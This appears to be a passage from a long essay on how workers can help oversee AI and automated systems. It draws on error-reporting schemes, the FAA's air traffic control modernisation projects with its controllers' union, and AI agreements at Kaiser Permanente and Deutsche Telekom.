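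The parties would also need to loosen the exclusion of harmful events. A switch left in the wrong position usually causes no accident, but a wrongly refused refund has already hurt a customer by the time the worker realises her mistake. If the scheme accepted only reports of near misses, it would miss most of the errors worth correcting. The parties could instead protect reports of ordinary errors and agree that the company will separately investigate more serious ones, such as those that lose more than $5,000 or leak private data. Deliberate fraud would stay outside the scheme, as it does in aviation.

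Allowing late reports matters more in refund work than in flying. A pilot usually knows at once that she flew at the wrong altitude, but a refund worker may learn only from a complaint three weeks later that the claim for a torn coat was genuine. A deadline of 24 hours after the error would exclude her report through no fault of her own. The 24 hours could instead start when she discovers the error, and the review committee could decide doubtful cases.

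Removing names from error reports may not make them anonymous. If six people work a shift, the ticket number and the time are enough to identify the worker who approved a refund. But engineers need the full conversation to find the fault. A neutral recipient could search the log for similar cases handled by several workers and send the engineers the whole batch. That would hide who had reported what and show whether the agent had made the mistake once or many times.

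The committee would need supervisors, managers and someone to fill the regulator's role, since no public body oversees most AI customer service agents. An outside auditor could fill that role if both sides helped choose one. Without such a person, a committee with equal numbers from each side could deadlock over every awkward report. The agent's supplier should probably attend when its software is at fault, but without a vote on whether a worker deserves protection. The supplier would have to promise not to give workers' names to their employer.

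Protection for workers who report errors would have to cover temporary and contract staff. An airline has to justify punishing a pilot, but a call centre can stop giving shifts to an agency worker who reports too many errors. Workers would also need paid time to write reports. Somebody with a 300-second timer and three other conversations open won't spend five minutes describing an error she has already fixed.

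Managers could reasonably object that the scheme would protect careless people. A worker might approve everything without reading it and file a report whenever a complaint arrived. The agreement can deal with this by protecting workers from penalties for their reports, but not for poor performance in general. If planted errors or an audit showed that a worker wasn't checking refunds, the company could retrain her or move her to other work, as long as it hadn't used her reports to single her out. This distinction would be hard to enforce when the audit and the report concerned the same refund, and the committee would have to settle such cases.

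Protection from punishment affects only whether people report. For the company to correct more errors, the scheme must also oblige somebody to act. The committee could set a date for each repair, check whether the error has come back and tell the team what happened, as the railway system does. It could also be allowed to restrict the agent's permissions while a serious fault remains unfixed. Managers would probably resist this power more than the confidentiality rules, because they would give up some control over output.

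Existing schemes for AI incidents do little for a worker who wants to report an agent's routine errors. The nonprofit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, including agent supervisors, but mainly collects cases that have already appeared in the news. The OECD's incident monitor also works from news stories. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models. An ordinary refund error would rarely make the news and would fall far below the threshold of either law. A worker who reported one to the database would have no protection from her employer, and neither her representatives nor the company's engineers would have any duty to look at it.

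## Air traffic controllers and new control systems in the United States

Protected reporting covers systems already in use, but American air traffic controllers have also fought over systems before they started using them. Their employer, the FAA, ordered three large computer systems for them between 1988 and 2002. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), played a different role in each, and government auditors followed all three. The systems displayed aircraft and flight data, and controllers still made the decisions. None was an AI agent, so the case is mostly about the equipment people use to supervise.

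### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA wanted the Advanced Automation System to replace the computers and workstations in airport towers, in the terminal facilities that guide aircraft near airports, and in the en route centres that guide them at high altitude. IBM won the main contract in 1988, when the FAA expected the project to cost $4.3 billion. By late 1993 the estimate was $5.9 billion, and the new workstations for en route centres were about three years late.

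In *Advanced Automation System*, Li (1994) testified about the project for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. He blamed the project's problems on an overambitious plan, weak oversight of IBM and the FAA's indecision about requirements such as the format of the electronic strips that would show controllers each flight's details. Later in 1994 the FAA restructured the project and cancelled the part for terminal facilities.

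The FAA had asked controllers for their views. It had even developed a demonstration facility to learn their concerns early, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*. But the developers found that preferences often changed when they asked a different group of controllers. *Human Factors Lessons Learned in the Design and Implementation*, a review of several such projects, suggests that this one suffered from too much information about users' preferences. Li's testimony doesn't show how much of the delay came from controllers' changing opinions, and the plan's other faults were probably enough to make it fail.

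### STARS and the controllers' objections

In September 1996 the FAA ordered the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, or STARS, from Raytheon. It was to cost $940 million and go to 172 terminal facilities. To save time, the FAA chose a product based on systems for controllers in other countries and cut the schedule for development and testing from an estimated 32 months to 25. The FAA acknowledged in its plan that this left no time to design the system around its users.

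At the beginning, a NATCA member led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers helped select Raytheon. After that, the union's role was only advisory, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997). Until autumn 1997, the FAA didn't ask controllers from a range of facilities to evaluate what Raytheon was building.

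The early requirements were too general to protect the controllers. The contract called for a shelf with room for a notepad, for example. Raytheon's shelf had room, but only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position. Similarly, a refund team could win a requirement that the screen show the customer's photograph, then find that the photograph takes three clicks to reach.

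Other objections were more serious. Menus opened in opaque windows that could hide an aircraft. On the old equipment, a controller changed the brightness by turning a knob while watching the traffic, but STARS required four keystrokes and the trackball. Maintenance technicians complained that the main system and its backup displayed different alarms for the same kind of problem.

Nextgov's *Controllers* (1997) reports that controllers who felt ignored complained to Frank Wolf, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for transport spending, and that he asked the Inspector General to investigate. At a hearing that October, the Inspector General criticised the FAA for limiting its evaluations and for having no formal process to identify, rank and resolve users' problems. The FAA did have such a process for another new display system. Two agreements it signed with NATCA in 1996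 required a scientific evaluation of the interface and assigned a working group that included controllers to resolve disputes. The Inspector General reported that this process had found numerous problems, but gave no figures on whether the finished displays were safer or cheaper.

### The human factors review and the redesign

*Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System Human Factors Review* (STARS Human Factors Team, 1997) describes a week-long test of an early version of STARS in December 1997. Twelve controllers took part, along with seven specialists in human factors, the study of how equipment should fit people's abilities and limits. After two days of training, the controllers handled simulated Boston traffic in six one-hour runs. One controller worked at each position while others watched, and they discussed the problems with a specialist after each run.

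They listed 98 problems. Some controllers concentrated so hard on a menu window that they missed aircraft their colleagues were handing over to them. The cursor sometimes jumped while a controller was typing, and a command typed in the wrong window could do something unintended. Controllers rated how well the system supported their work at an average of 1.8 out of 7. The specialists were less negative, but most of their answers were also unfavourable.

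The team acknowledged that its review had weaknesses. It didn't compare STARS with the old equipment or collect objective data on performance. Some of the 98 problems may have come from the simulation, and others from the controllers' lack of practice. The controllers' representatives asked the team not to hand out its questionnaire about the training. NATCA's representative instead gave the team a statement saying that the training had been adequate and that only the equipment and software could be at fault. Representatives of workers who supervise AI agents would likewise know about the agents' faults and also have a position to argue for.

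By July 1998 the FAA said it had fixed 97 of the 98 problems. The last concerned "history trails", the marks behind an aircraft that help a controller judge how sharply it is turning. Nextgov's *FAA modernization under fire again* reports that NATCA refused to take part in a study of solutions that the FAA had drawn up without the union. A local union official said that none of the solutions worked and that a better one would cost more. The FAA could probably have avoided the dispute by involving controllers before it chose which solutions to study. But NATCA's refusal delayed a comparison that might have shown whether one of them was good enough.

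The redesign was expensive. Stefani (2001), in *Efforts to Develop and Deploy the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System*, reported for the Inspector General that STARS needed more than 400,000 lines of new code. The estimated cost had risen to $1.4 billion, and the FAA expected to finish the national rollout four years late. GAO's *National Airspace System* reports that the FAA itself said involving controllers and technicians only just before deployment had contributed to $500 million in extra costs and a five-year delay at the first site.

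Military controllers, however, adopted the original version. Civilian controllers may have exaggerated its faults, or may have had busier airspace and different habits. The auditors don't report a comparison of errors made with the two versions, so it is unclear how much the $500 million improved safety.

### What structured user involvement means

The FAA collected too many user opinions for the Advanced Automation System, then too few, too late, for STARS. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* recommends structured user involvement instead. Users would have a defined role at every stage of development and specific tasks, such as trying a prototype and answering set questions about it. They would work alongside human factors specialists, and the developers would check everyone's opinions against measured performance.

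Users don't always work best with the design they prefer. Volunteers are also a poor sample, because they tend to be more skilled and keener on technology than their colleagues, and a control system has to work for "a below average controller on a bad day".

Testing a system can reveal problems that users would miss if they were only asked for their opinion. An early collision-warning device for pilots gave negative instructions such as "Don't Climb". In simulations, pilots responded wrongly to these half the time, for example by climbing, so the developers removed them all. Pilots who had only read a list of the proposed instructions might well have approved them.

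Applied to the refund job, the method could look like this:

| Stage | What users do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Describe their tasks and working conditions | Workers from every shift list what they need to see before approving a refund |
| Prototype | Perform set tasks and answer the same questions | Each worker goes through the same 40 refunds on a mock-up |
| Choice of design | Use each version while specialists record the results | The shop compares how many planted errors workers catch on two screens |
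| Final test | Do realistic work with the finished system | New and experienced workers use it late in a shift, with four conversations open |

*Human Factors Lessons Learned* describes one success, a tool that advises controllers on runways and landing order. Engineers, specialists and controllers developed it together, and tests of prototypes led to many changes. In a 1996 trial at Dallas/Fort Worth, it raised the number of take-offs and landings from 102 to 120 an hour. This increase doesn't show that the tool reduced errors, and the tool might have worked almost as well with less help from controllers.

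Structured involvement differs from formal voice. An employer could run every test in the table and ignore the results, while a union with a veto could use it to defend the preferences of its most outspoken members. The agreements for the other display system combined the two by requiring a scientific evaluation and giving the union a part in deciding how to respond to the findings.

### ERAM and the union's return

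In 2002 the FAA hired Lockheed Martin to replace the 40-year-old computer system at its 20 en route centres. The new system, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), was to cost about $2.1 billion and be running at every centre by the end of 2010. In 2005 GAO still found it on time and within budget.

Relations between the FAA and its controllers then broke down. In 2006, after contract talks failed, the agency imposed its own rules on pay and work. In *Reauthorization of the FAA* (2009), NATCA's president, Forrey, told the Senate that the FAA was preventing any meaningful collaboration on new technology. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2012) supports much of this complaint. It found that ERAM dated from a time when controllers took no part in designing and testing new systems, and that the FAA had therefore missed problems it could have dealt with early.

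Later in 2009, an operational test at Salt Lake Center failed. Controllers lost information about aircraft on their screens after a backup system took over. The problems affected all five neighbouring centres and delayed some flights. In AVweb's *NATCA, FAA Spar Over NextGen Implementation Snags*, the union blames a rushed test and the FAA's refusal to work with it. An FAA spokeswoman replied that such tests are the normal way to find bugs. She said controllers had been involved, although the union had no official part in the planning.

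The FAA asked NATCA to join the project that year. According to NATCA's *World ATM Congress* (2017), the union's leaders worried that people would blame the union if ERAM failed, even though the agency had already set the requirements. They agreed to join anyway. In March 2010, with the union's support, the FAA stopped all tests on live traffic. A later agreement assigned 16 controllers to check software fixes with the contractor's engineers.

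ERAM's problems continued after the union joined. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) describes critical failures at both test centres, Salt Lake City and Seattle, in late 2010. Early in 2011, an FAA safety team identified 17 hazards and concluded that ERAM wasn't ready for more centres. FAA managers declared it ready anyway. Joint working groups of FAA and NATCA members then called for a halt, and the agency cancelled plans to start at three new centres that April. The two sides agreed on which functions were essential and on a plan to deal with 117 problems before expanding.

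The halt may have prevented more failures. After Salt Lake City lost the system again in November 2011, engineers testing an emergency fix discovered a critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year. The defect could have caused the system to fail at one or more of the new centres. The working groups hadn't known about it, but they had correctly judged that the system was too unstable to expand.

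Controllers, technicians and testers also argued against the FAA's plan to remove a separate backup system. ERAM's own two channels had sometimes failed together, and the safety team agreed that the centres needed a backup of a different kind. The FAA modified the separate system so that it could stay in use.

In June 2011 the FAA added $330 million to ERAM's budget and moved its completion to August 2014, 44 months later than planned. Seattle had two more critical failures the following spring, and the Inspector General warned that the extra cost could exceed $500 million. NATCA says the last centre switched to ERAM full-time in 2015.

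### How much the union's part explains

| System | Controllers' part | Estimated cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System | Gave many opinions, with little structure | $4.3 billion in 1988, $5.9 billion in 1993 | New en route workstations about three years late by 1994 |
| STARS | Helped write the requirements, then had little influence until late 1997 | $940 million in 1996, $2.7 billion in 2011 | First site about five years late |
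| ERAM | None through the union until 2009, then joint testing and planning | $2.15 billion in 2003, $2.48 billion in 2011 | 44 months |

ERAM, which the FAA designed without the union, had the smallest percentage increase in cost, so it is hard to argue that the union's absence was the main cause of the overruns. This doesn't show that excluding controllers saved money, because the systems differed in size and difficulty and the FAA changed its requirements for STARS more than once.

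The auditors found many other causes. ERAM had an unrealistic schedule and weak testing, and the FAA paid the contractor more than $150 million in cost incentives despite the overruns. Senior programme officials also suppressed bad news. In GAO's 2005 review of 16 large systems, too little involvement of the people concerned contributed to problems in four, while funding below the planned level contributed in eight. For one of those four, a satellite navigation system, the FAA should have consulted outside technical experts earlier, rather than users.

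ERAM's recovery is just as hard to attribute to the union. Around the time NATCA returned, the FAA also signed a new labour contract, appointed new managers and spent nearly $16 million a month on repairs. The union's return also did not solve the FAA's problems with other systems. AIN's *IG* (2014) reports that the agency had still not settled the software requirements for STARS at 11 large facilities. NATCA says it took part from the start in a later project, a system for sending text messages between controllers and pilots, and that the first phase finished three years early and under budget. That is encouraging, but it is the union's own account of one project, and the FAA had by then learned from ERAM's mistakes.

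Costs and delays are easier to find than effects on safety because the FAA had to justify its spending to Congress. The Inspector General reported that each failure of both ERAM channels caused a brief loss of air traffic control, but the audits don't compare controllers' errors before and after the union joined. A delay could have improved safety by keeping a faulty system out of busy airspace.

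The case best supports the narrower claim that people who do the work find serious faults that a supplier's tests miss, and that finding them late is expensive. Any representative group of controllers might have found those faults, but the union probably made them harder to ignore because it could negotiate a formal role in testing and help stop an expansion that managers had already approved.

### What agent supervisors lack

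Controllers had unusual advantages. They need certification, so the FAA can't quickly replace them. Their union, NATCA, counted 3,356 controllers who left in the two years after the agency imposed its work rules, although the FAA said it had long expected a wave of retirements. By 2009, 27 percent of the workforce was still in training, up from 15 percent in 2004. NATCA represented more than 15,000 controllers and already had a formal role in reviewing their error reports. When the FAA ignored them, they could turn to Congress, which controlled the agency's budget and could order an investigation.

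Even with these advantages, controllers had no official say through their union in the design of ERAM. A refund worker with no union or public auditor, whom the shop can replace within weeks, would find it much harder to get a bad screen changed. The right to an independent test before the agent gets wider permissions might help her more than a seat at a meeting.

The shop she works for has an easier technical problem, because it can try two refund screens in the same week without endangering anyone and can change a timer in minutes. But it would have to repeat the tests with each new model.

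The FAA could also return to the old system when ERAM failed, because it had kept that system running for about $1.4 million a month and still had people who could use it. If a company lays off its experienced refund staff as soon as an agent seems reliable, its supervisors may have nothing to switch back to when they ask to halt the agent.

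## Company agreements on AI at Kaiser Permanente and in Germany

The American air traffic controllers' union had no official part in planning ERAM until the system had failed a major test. Some employers and worker representatives have instead tried to agree on general rules for AI before most of it arrives. Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit American health insurer with its own hospitals and clinics, and Deutsche Telekom, Europe's largest telecommunications company, both have such agreements. There are no published figures yet on errors under either agreement. But Kaiser had introduced software with its unions once before, and a researcher measured the results.

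### A booking system in 16 clinics

In July 2005, Kaiser's clinics around Portland, Oregon, replaced their appointment-booking software. With the old software, the staff who answered the phones could settle only about 40 percent of requests. Large parts of a doctor's schedule often appeared as unavailable, so staff had to transfer the patient to a medical assistant, who might be busy. Patients who called back had to start over.

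That April, Kaiser had agreed with its unions to extend existing job and wage protections to the new technology and to pay for union coordinators on the project teams. The Portland coordinators recruited "super-users", support staff who learned the software first. About 15 to 20 served at any one time, leaving their usual jobs for several months to travel between clinics, train colleagues and collect suggestions for the project's leaders. Frontline staff pointed out through them that the clinics couldn't switch one at a time because patients used several clinics and departments, so all the clinics switched together. The super-users also had to explain to unhappy colleagues why some of the training would take place on evenings and weekends.

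Staff at some clinics often saw the super-users, while staff at others said nobody had asked for their ideas. In *Technological Change at Work*, Litwin (2010) used these differences to test whether involvement made the software more useful. He combined about 43,000 answers to Kaiser's patient survey, from October 2004 to August 2007, with his own survey of 396 employees who booked appointments. He scored staff involvement at each clinic using eight questions, such as whether staff felt their suggestions had been valued and whether they relied on a super-user.

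In a clinic with average involvement, patients' satisfaction with the time it took to book by phone rose by 0.42 standard deviations once the new software was in use. In a clinic with involvement one standard deviation above average, it rose by 0.69. Clinics with more involvement also improved more on whether patients could book with the first person they spoke to.

The comparison has several strengths. The clinics used the same software for the same work, and the region chose the date, so no clinic could wait until it felt ready. Patients rated the result and staff rated the involvement, so one group's tendency to give high ratings couldn't have produced both scores.

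The study's main weakness is that Litwin surveyed the staff only once, in autumn 2007, two years after the switch. People at clinics where the software worked well may have remembered being consulted more than they were. Good management could also explain both why staff were consulted and why the software worked. Clinics with more involved staff seem to have started 0.14 standard deviations behind the others and ended about 0.13 ahead, so about half of their extra gain may have been catching up, although the estimate of the starting gap is uncertain.

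The study also can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of good training. Only 15 percent of the staff had made a specific suggestion, such as a shortcut for a common series of clicks, while about 40 percent relied on a super-user. If most of the benefit came from having a knowledgeable colleague nearby, an employer could provide one without giving staff a say.

Patients' satisfaction with booking is also weak evidence of how well workers catch an agent's errors, which the person approving them can miss. Super-users helped their colleagues use the software, which is different from helping them question its output. A refund team could copy the role, but its super-users would need to teach colleagues the agent's typical mistakes.

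### What Kaiser agreed to in 2025

The 2025 agreement covers the employees whom the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents, roughly 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997. Early on, they agreed to protect workers from layoffs when technology changes. The partnership also created "unit-based teams", in which a department's staff and managers, often with its doctors, meet regularly to improve how they work. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams.

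Between May and August 2025, 17 union and 17 management representatives at Kaiser Permanente met six times, for two or three days each, to negotiate about AI. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks from direct observation. In 2024 Kochan, an emeritus professor at MIT, had presented ideas to the unions and then to a joint committee. He suggested forming the negotiating group and proposed a framework for involving workers at every stage of a technology's introduction. During the negotiations the researchers were supposed to observe and not advise, though Kochan repeated his presentation at both sides' request. The researchers did not attend management's private meetings, and Kaiser and the unions could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers call the agreement a landmark. Their ties to the parties are a reason to discount that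 judgment a little, but they are also frank about what the agreement leaves out.

The agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, *AI and Technology* (2025), is public. It sets up a task force, with five members from each side, to deal with projects affecting at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. The unit-based teams are to suggest uses for AI, and Kaiser is to improve the database that tracks their projects so that good ideas can spread. How much power the agreement gives workers depends largely on the verbs it uses.

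| Wording | What it gives workers | What it leaves to Kaiser |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser "will inform the union" of new AI for monitoring productivity or performance | A right to be told, which the union can enforce under its local contract | How early to tell it, which follows "local practice" |
| The task force will "share and discuss" national projects | A chance to hear plans and object | Whether to go ahead |
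| It will "make recommendations" on development, implementation and training | A way to put proposals to senior managers | Whether to follow them, or to explain a refusal |
| It will "guide" communication, education and training | Influence over what staff learn | Writing the training plans |
| Employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology | A promise that input will count somewhere | At which stages, since the list only says what they "may include" |
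| AI will complement staff judgment with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" | Support for the idea that people can overrule a system | When intervening is appropriate |

"Inform" is the strongest verb in the table, because a union can show that Kaiser didn't do it. The agreement gives workers a formal voice because it is in their contracts, but only at the level of consultation, because "discuss" and "recommend" leave the decision with management. In one respect it is weaker than consultation under the European directive, which entitles representatives to a reasoned response. The Kaiser agreement preserves any rights the local unions already had to be notified of changes and to bargain over their effects.

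The text doesn't cover how staff should report an AI system's errors, how much of its output they should review or how much time they should have to review it. The task force could take up any of these. But if the online shop had signed the same text, it could keep the 30-second timer, though it would have to tell the union about new AI that timed its refund workers.

### The argument over when involvement begins

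The hardest dispute was about when workers should first have a say. Union representatives wanted to take part from "inception", which to them meant deciding what problem a technology should solve and comparing possible solutions. They described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before consulting staff, and others on which it had consulted staff but ignored their answers. In some cases, managers thought workers could realistically join only once Kaiser began planning a tool's introduction, by which time it would normally have chosen the tool.

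Managers worried that a contractual right to involvement at "inception" might lead to endless grievances over whether Kaiser had consulted the unions early enough, because ideas and pilots came from many directions. Some decisions also involved confidential or financial information, and Kaiser's regions and units often bought technology separately. The unions replied that late involvement caused the very delays that managers wanted to avoid. The history of STARS, the terminal system that American air traffic controllers criticised in 1997, supports the unions, although that case concerned one system and Kaiser has many.

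The agreement calls the task force "a forum for early engagement" but leaves the task force to work out what that means. A clearer rule could require consultation before events that both sides can date. For example, an employer might have to consult supervisors before it signs a contract with a supplier, and again before an agent first handles a real customer's case.

Union members repeatedly asked for a complete list of the AI tools Kaiser already used, and managers repeatedly answered that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute this partly to Kaiser's decentralised purchasing. If so, Kaiser itself may not have known about all the AI tools its staff were supervising.

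The parties also argued about the word "override". Managers said the law already required licensed clinicians to make their own decisions. The unions also represented staff without a licence, and wanted to protect their right to depart from an AI recommendation too. The parties compromised by saying that AI should complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", adding "professional practice" for staff without a clinical licence. A refund worker has no professional licence either, so she would depend on such wording, which is vague.

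The unions had also suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, where they would have been closer to the decisions. Managers objected that these committees handled confidential matters and needed technical expertise. Few of the managers in the negotiations chose technology, and some union members wondered who did. The agreement includes only an "intent" that the task force will have senior leaders with experience in technology. Kochan and colleagues recommend appointing the executives who decide which technology Kaiser buys. Without them, the task force could end up advising people who can't act on its advice.

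### After the strikes

Kaiser and the Alliance finished the AI agreement in August 2025, but the wage talks went badly. The Alliance's unions went on strike for five days in October, and one of them, representing nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck for another four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser announced that it would no longer negotiate nationally with the Alliance. The local unions settled in March, and both sides attached the AI agreement to each local contract. They also promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss rebuilding the partnership.

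The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, so its deadline fell in July 2026 or later. Kochan and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, still treats the task force's launch as a future step and reports no results. It therefore describes the parties' promises but can't show whether Kaiser has withdrawn, delayed or changed any AI system because of the agreement.

Kaiser could test what its agreement achieves by training its 3,500 teams in random order and comparing how many planted errors trained and waiting teams catch. The agreement requires the task force to develop ways of assessing its own effectiveness but doesn't specify any measures, and submitted ideas would be easier to count than caught errors.

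In *Sophisticated IT as a Cornerstone of Workforce Transformation in Integrated Delivery Systems*, Nixon (2015) compared employees in an earlier Kaiser survey who said they were heavily involved in their unit-based team with those who said they were barely involved. Among the heavily involved, the share who found it easy to speak up about errors was 24 percentage points higher, and the share who said they could influence decisions about their own work was 42 points higher. Departments in the top fifth for involvement also had an injury rate 18 percent lower than those in the bottom fifth.

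For the first two figures, the same people rated both their involvement and their workplace, so those who liked their jobs may have rated everything highly. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already feel safe speaking up are more likely to join in. Or a good manager might encourage people both to join in and to speak up, as in the hospital units where Edmondson found more reported errors under better-liked nurse managers. Nixon worked in the Kaiser office responsible for the partnership. The slides also don't adjust for the kind of work each department did, and an operating theatre and a billing office could differ in both injuries and involvement for reasons unrelated to teams.

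The survey also measured how easy people found it to speak up, not how often they did. Kaiser could check whether they spoke up by comparing the teams' answers with the errors they reported and, separately, with the errors an audit found.

### Kaiser staff outside the agreement

Some Kaiser employees in other unions describe a very different relationship with its technology. The California Nurses Association bargains for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of whom advise patients by phone from call centres. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for over an hour until the police arrived, knowing it would raise her average call time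 for weeks. Another said that fear of a reprimand had kept her from comforting a woman who had just learned she was dying.

Kaiser replied that it doesn't use average call times to assess performance, and that people review and oversee any tools used in its call centres. This contradicts the nurses' account, which they gave when their union was about to negotiate a new contract. CalMatters, the news organisation that The Markup belongs to, asked the state regulator in 2024 for patients' complaints about Kaiser's call times and found none. This is weak evidence that the calls were safe, because patients may never know they missed a piece of advice. The nurses don't know either, since their contact with patients ends with the call.

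Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses get lower scores when they used their professional judgment to overrule the software's recommendations. In the same way, an employer who scored refund workers on how often they agreed with the AI agent would teach them to stop looking for its mistakes.

In summer 2024, according to the nurses, Kaiser also began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients on calls. One nurse said it graded them wrongly "all the time". Nurses organised a petition asking for more transparency and a say, and the test ended that November, although managers told union representatives it might return. Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool. The petition may have ended the test, or Kaiser may have finished it or found that the tool didn't work.

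The nurses' contract already requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes doesn't, and it now asks members to report any AI they come across. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a second group of unions in the partnership, has a similar campaign, even though it has a committee that discusses AI with Kaiser. The coalition complains that managers too often introduce AI without notice. If so, neither a notification clause nor a committee seat guarantees that workers hear about a system in time, and the Alliance's task force could run into the same problem.

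The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California, rejected a proposed committee on AI. Two of Kaiser's personnel executives, Sims and Smith (2026), told staff in *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* that the company had proposed a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to provide "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care, much like the committees Kaiser had negotiated with its partnership unions. They wrote that the union had rejected the idea "without engaging on its substance".

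According to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026), the union instead asked for a promise that AI would not replace therapists. It said Kaiser had resisted this while proposing to make layoffs easier. The Alliance's members already had protection against layoffs, which may be why they could accept an advisory task force. A therapist who thinks an AI system may take her job has less to gain from recommending improvements to it. The insurer in British Columbia had settled the question of jobs before it asked its staff to help design the new claims system.

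The mental health union also complained to the state regulator that Kaiser screened new patients with algorithms and unlicensed clerks instead of clinicians. Kaiser answered that it doesn't use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, that it trains clerks to pass emergencies to clinical staff, and that patients can phone a person at any point in the online process. The regulator's answer would be better evidence about safety than either side's statement.

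The union found an ally on San Francisco's governing board, where a member planned a resolution urging Kaiser to accept contract language under which AI would help therapists and not replace them. The city's public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the previous year. Few refund workers would have such an ally. Large customers gave the safety committees in Bangladesh much of their power, and a big enough customer could do the same for workers who supervise AI.

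### Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto

In October 2022, Deutsche Telekom and its group works council, which represents employees across the corporation, signed the *KI Manifest*. It rules out AI that analyses or influences employees' emotions, so the tool that rated nurses' empathy would break its rules. It also requires people to make any personnel decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and lets employees demand a review when a system's conclusions affect them.

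The manifesto is much more detailed than Kaiser's text about what the employer must disclose. For each AI system that affects employees, the company fills in a profile that describes its data sources, how far it may draw conclusions on its own, and how the company plans to check its quality in use and respond to an emergency. The profile also includes a proposed risk rating. For the refund job, the works council would learn from the profile that the agent may pay up to $100 on its own and who would notice if it started paying the wrong people.

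*Gute IT digital mitbestimmen* (2022), published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German unions, explains that the council had been using slow, largely paper-era methods to deal with digital systems. The council therefore switched to these standard profiles, managed with project software and tied to a definition of "good IT" from the employees' point of view. A standard form is one practical answer to the worry among managers at Kaiser that involving workers would slow everything down.

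A joint expert group, with four members from each side, advises on high-risk systems and on disputes about how risky a system is. Each side must vote as a bloc, so any disagreement between them ends in a tie, and the group can only make recommendations. It has hardly more formal power than Kaiser's task force, but differs in what the works council can do if the company ignores a recommendation.

| | Kaiser and the Alliance | Deutsche Telekom |
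|---|---|---|
| Joint body | Five members a side, makes recommendations | Four members a side, makes recommendations |
| What the employer discloses | New AI that monitors staff, and plans affecting several markets | A profile of every AI system that affects employees |
| Checks on a system in use | Task force discusses problems with national projects | Works councils can demand an extra check if there are signs of misuse or malfunction |
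| Part of frontline staff | Unit-based teams suggest uses | Affected employees help analyse hazards during testing or training |
| Protection for people who report problems | None in the AI agreement | No penalty for reporting improper use |
| Main leverage | Contracts, strikes and a long partnership | Legal rights of consent and very high union membership |

Some of Telekom's provisions come close to what agent supervisors would need. Employees can report improper use of AI to the expert group or the works council without any consequences for their jobs. This protection covers reports of use that breaks the rules, but probably not reports of an agent that wrongly refuses a customer's claim while working as the company intended. The manifesto also doesn't clearly protect a worker who reports her own error.

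How closely the expert group examines a system also depends on the risk to employees, not to customers. A refund agent that never monitors staff but shortchanges one customer in fifty might get a low rating. The unions' members would be well protected from the agent, but customers would not. Works councils could still demand an extra check if they saw signs that the agent was going wrong, but whether they did would depend largely on whether they saw customers' losses as their responsibility.

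The manifesto's definition of AI could also exclude some agents. It covers learning systems that develop and optimise themselves, but many agents run on a language model that stays the same until the supplier replaces it, so an employer might argue that they don't learn. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) cites disputes in which German employers used a similarly narrow definition to limit the works council's say. At Telekom this argument would have a limited effect, because the company's general agreement on IT systems applies whether or not an agent counts as AI.

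### What gave the works councils leverage

Haipeter and colleagues report that Telekom's newer company agreements include a veto for the works council, which the manifesto doesn't mention. The veto matters because German councils' right of consent over monitoring technology covers most software that records who did what, so a company that wants to switch on an agent with a detailed log has good reason to address the council's other concerns too. Nearly 80 percent of Telekom's employees belong to a union, a legacy of its past as a state company. Its group works council has 27 members and its own IT committee.

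Councils elsewhere have used the same right mainly to protect privacy. Haipeter and colleagues describe German warehouses and factories that introduced wearable devices and digital assistants. The works councils accepted that the technology would save labour in exchange for limits on using the data to judge performance. A similar bargain for the refund team might stop managers from using ticket times for discipline, while the company cut the shift from six workers to three. The remaining workers might report errors more freely but have less time to find them.

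Smaller firms have a harder time reaching agreements. A German union project offered works councils up to ten workshops each with consultants and union officials, to help them map and negotiate their companies' digital plans. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 reached an agreement, even though the councils had legal rights and outside help. Some of the others may not have needed one. Most of the agreements dealt with the council's right to take part in projects, not with the technology itself.

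Haipeter and colleagues base their account of Telekom on company documents and interviews with works council members. These sources are a good way to learn how the council negotiated, but they can't show what managers gave up or whether the systems worked better afterwards. The study gives no figures on errors, accidents or harm to customers. Telekom was also a partner in a publicly funded project on AI at work that was connected with the research.

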